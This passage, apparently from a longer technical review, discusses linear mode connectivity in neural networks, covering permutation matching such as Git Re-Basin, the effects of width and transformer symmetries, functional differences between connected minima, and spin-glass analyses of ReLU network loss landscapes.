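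The barrier shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/n}$, where $m$ is now the number of hidden units and $n$ the number of inputs. Halving this bound takes $2^n$ times as many units. For images with 784 pixels that is a factor of about $10^{236}$, so the theorem can't explain why networks of ordinary width have such low barriers.

Freeman and Bruna also found two networks that they could not connect. One had two inputs, three hidden units and two outputs, and it needed all 12 of its weights to map three points onto one another. The other was a copy with two hidden units swapped. Freeman and Bruna's search found no low-loss path between them. This is consistent with the theorem of Şimşek and colleagues, since the network had no spare hidden unit.

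### Matching the hidden units of two networks

If the order of the hidden units is arbitrary, the straight line between two networks mixes unrelated units. In the two-unit example, reordering the second network's units makes it identical to the first, and the barrier on the line disappears. According to *BUMP* (2026), Entezari and colleagues proposed in 2022 that this explains most barriers. They conjectured that networks found by stochastic gradient descent from different starting points are linearly mode connected once their units are in matching order. All runs would then end in one basin, apart from reorderings.

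Nobody can try all 512! orderings. In 2023 Ainsworth and colleagues published a family of matching algorithms called Git Re-Basin. One version compares the weights of the two networks and pairs the units to maximize total similarity. For a single layer, a standard algorithm finds the best pairing quickly. In a deep network, reordering one layer changes the best order for the next, so the method goes through the layers repeatedly until the pairings stop changing, and may miss the best overall order.

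These algorithms produced straight lines with low loss, but according to *BUMP* only for networks with layer normalisation that were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Widening every layer by a factor of 32 gives about a thousand times as many weights. Jordan and colleagues later extended the result to networks with batch normalisation and to networks without normalisation. Where the line still crosses a region of high loss, either the algorithm has missed a suitable order of the neurons or none exists, and we cannot determine which by searching networks of this size.

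Why width helps is also disputed. The usual explanation is that wider layers have more possible ways to order their neurons, so a good order is more likely to exist. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) finds that widening by itself makes a low-loss straight line much more likely. In its account, each layer of the averaged network outputs a weighted sum of the outputs of the corresponding layers in the two original networks, so the averaged network predicts like the two combined. If this is right, a low-loss line between two very wide networks is weak evidence that they found the same solution, because two different solutions could also be averaged this way.

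Transformers have other symmetries besides reordering. An attention layer computes inner products between lists of numbers called queries and keys. Rotating both lists in the same way leaves these products unchanged, so infinitely many weight settings are equivalent. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* aligns two models using this wider class of symmetries, and *BUMP* credits it with the first demonstration of linear mode connectivity for transformers. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of many subnetworks, *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) finds that reordering alone is enough for linear mode connectivity.

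*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) sums up this work by saying that the loss typically rises along a straight line between two networks' raw weights, but often stays low once the weights are aligned. The language models in such tests are small by current standards. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), for example, tests 12-layer versions of GPT-2.

Networks that share the first part of their training are easier to connect. In 2020 Frankle and colleagues copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies on differently ordered data. If the copies separated after a certain point, which came early in training for image classifiers, a straight line between the final networks had low loss without any matching. So the random initial weights and first steps of a run largely determine which of the many equivalent regions it ends in.

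### Connected networks that compute different functions

Permutation symmetry can't account for all the minima that training finds. Reordering a network's units doesn't change its output for any input. But when Garipov and colleagues independently trained ResNet-164 twice on CIFAR-100, the two networks predicted different classes for 19.97% of the test images, even though a low-loss curve joins the two networks.

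The function the network computes also changes along the curve. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network further along. Once the second network was about 40% of the way along, the pair had as low a test error as the pair of endpoints, so by then the two networks made sufficiently different mistakes. Averaging the predictions of 50 networks along a path with one bend gave a test error of 21.03%, compared with 22.0% for the two endpoints and 21.01% for three independent networks.

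Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the predictions of networks from the same run and from different runs. Networks from a single run made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart. Networks from independent runs made clearly different predictions, even though low-loss paths connected them. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) compares the features that networks rely on, counting two networks as similar if the same changes to an input leave their predictions unchanged. It reports that networks without a low-loss straight line between them are dissimilar in this sense.

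A flat region of the training loss can contain many functions, some of which do better on new data than others. The spin-glass model has no counterpart to this distinction because it has no test data.

### Random walks and clusters of solutions

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Loss Landscapes through the Lens of Spin Glass Theory*, looked for spin-glass structure directly in ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 64 to 1,024 units. They first took random walks from weights trained on MNIST, adding a small random number to every weight at each step. The loss stayed flat at first and then rose, and with the largest steps it levelled off at a high value. A random walk in so many dimensions almost never follows a narrow valley, so the rise does not show that the minimum is isolated.

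They then swapped up to 30 pairs of hidden units and measured the test loss on the straight line between the original network and the reordered one. The barrier rose with the number of swaps and was lower in larger networks. Liao and colleagues took the lower barriers in larger networks as a sign of a smoother landscape. But 30 swaps can move almost every unit in a layer of 64 and at most 6% of the units in a layer of 1,024, so one would expect a lower barrier in the wider network even if its landscape were no smoother. The barriers were also measured only along straight lines, and a curved path between the same two networks may have none.

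Liao and colleagues based their third test on Parisi's picture of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, in which low-energy configurations fall into groups within groups. They trained up to 200 networks from different starting points and measured the distance between the weights of every pair. In networks with up to 256 hidden units, the distances followed a bell curve. With 512 and 1,024 units, the distribution had several separate peaks, five at 1,024, and sorting the solutions by distance revealed blocks like those of a spin glass.

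This clustering appeared with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, but not with stochastic gradient descent. Both optimisers descend the same landscape, so the clusters may reflect how Adam moves rather than how the minima are arranged. The distances are also hard to interpret, because two networks that compute the same function can count as far apart. Liao and colleagues intended to remove the effect of reordered units, but their procedure sorts whole solutions into groups without matching the hidden units of one network with those of another.
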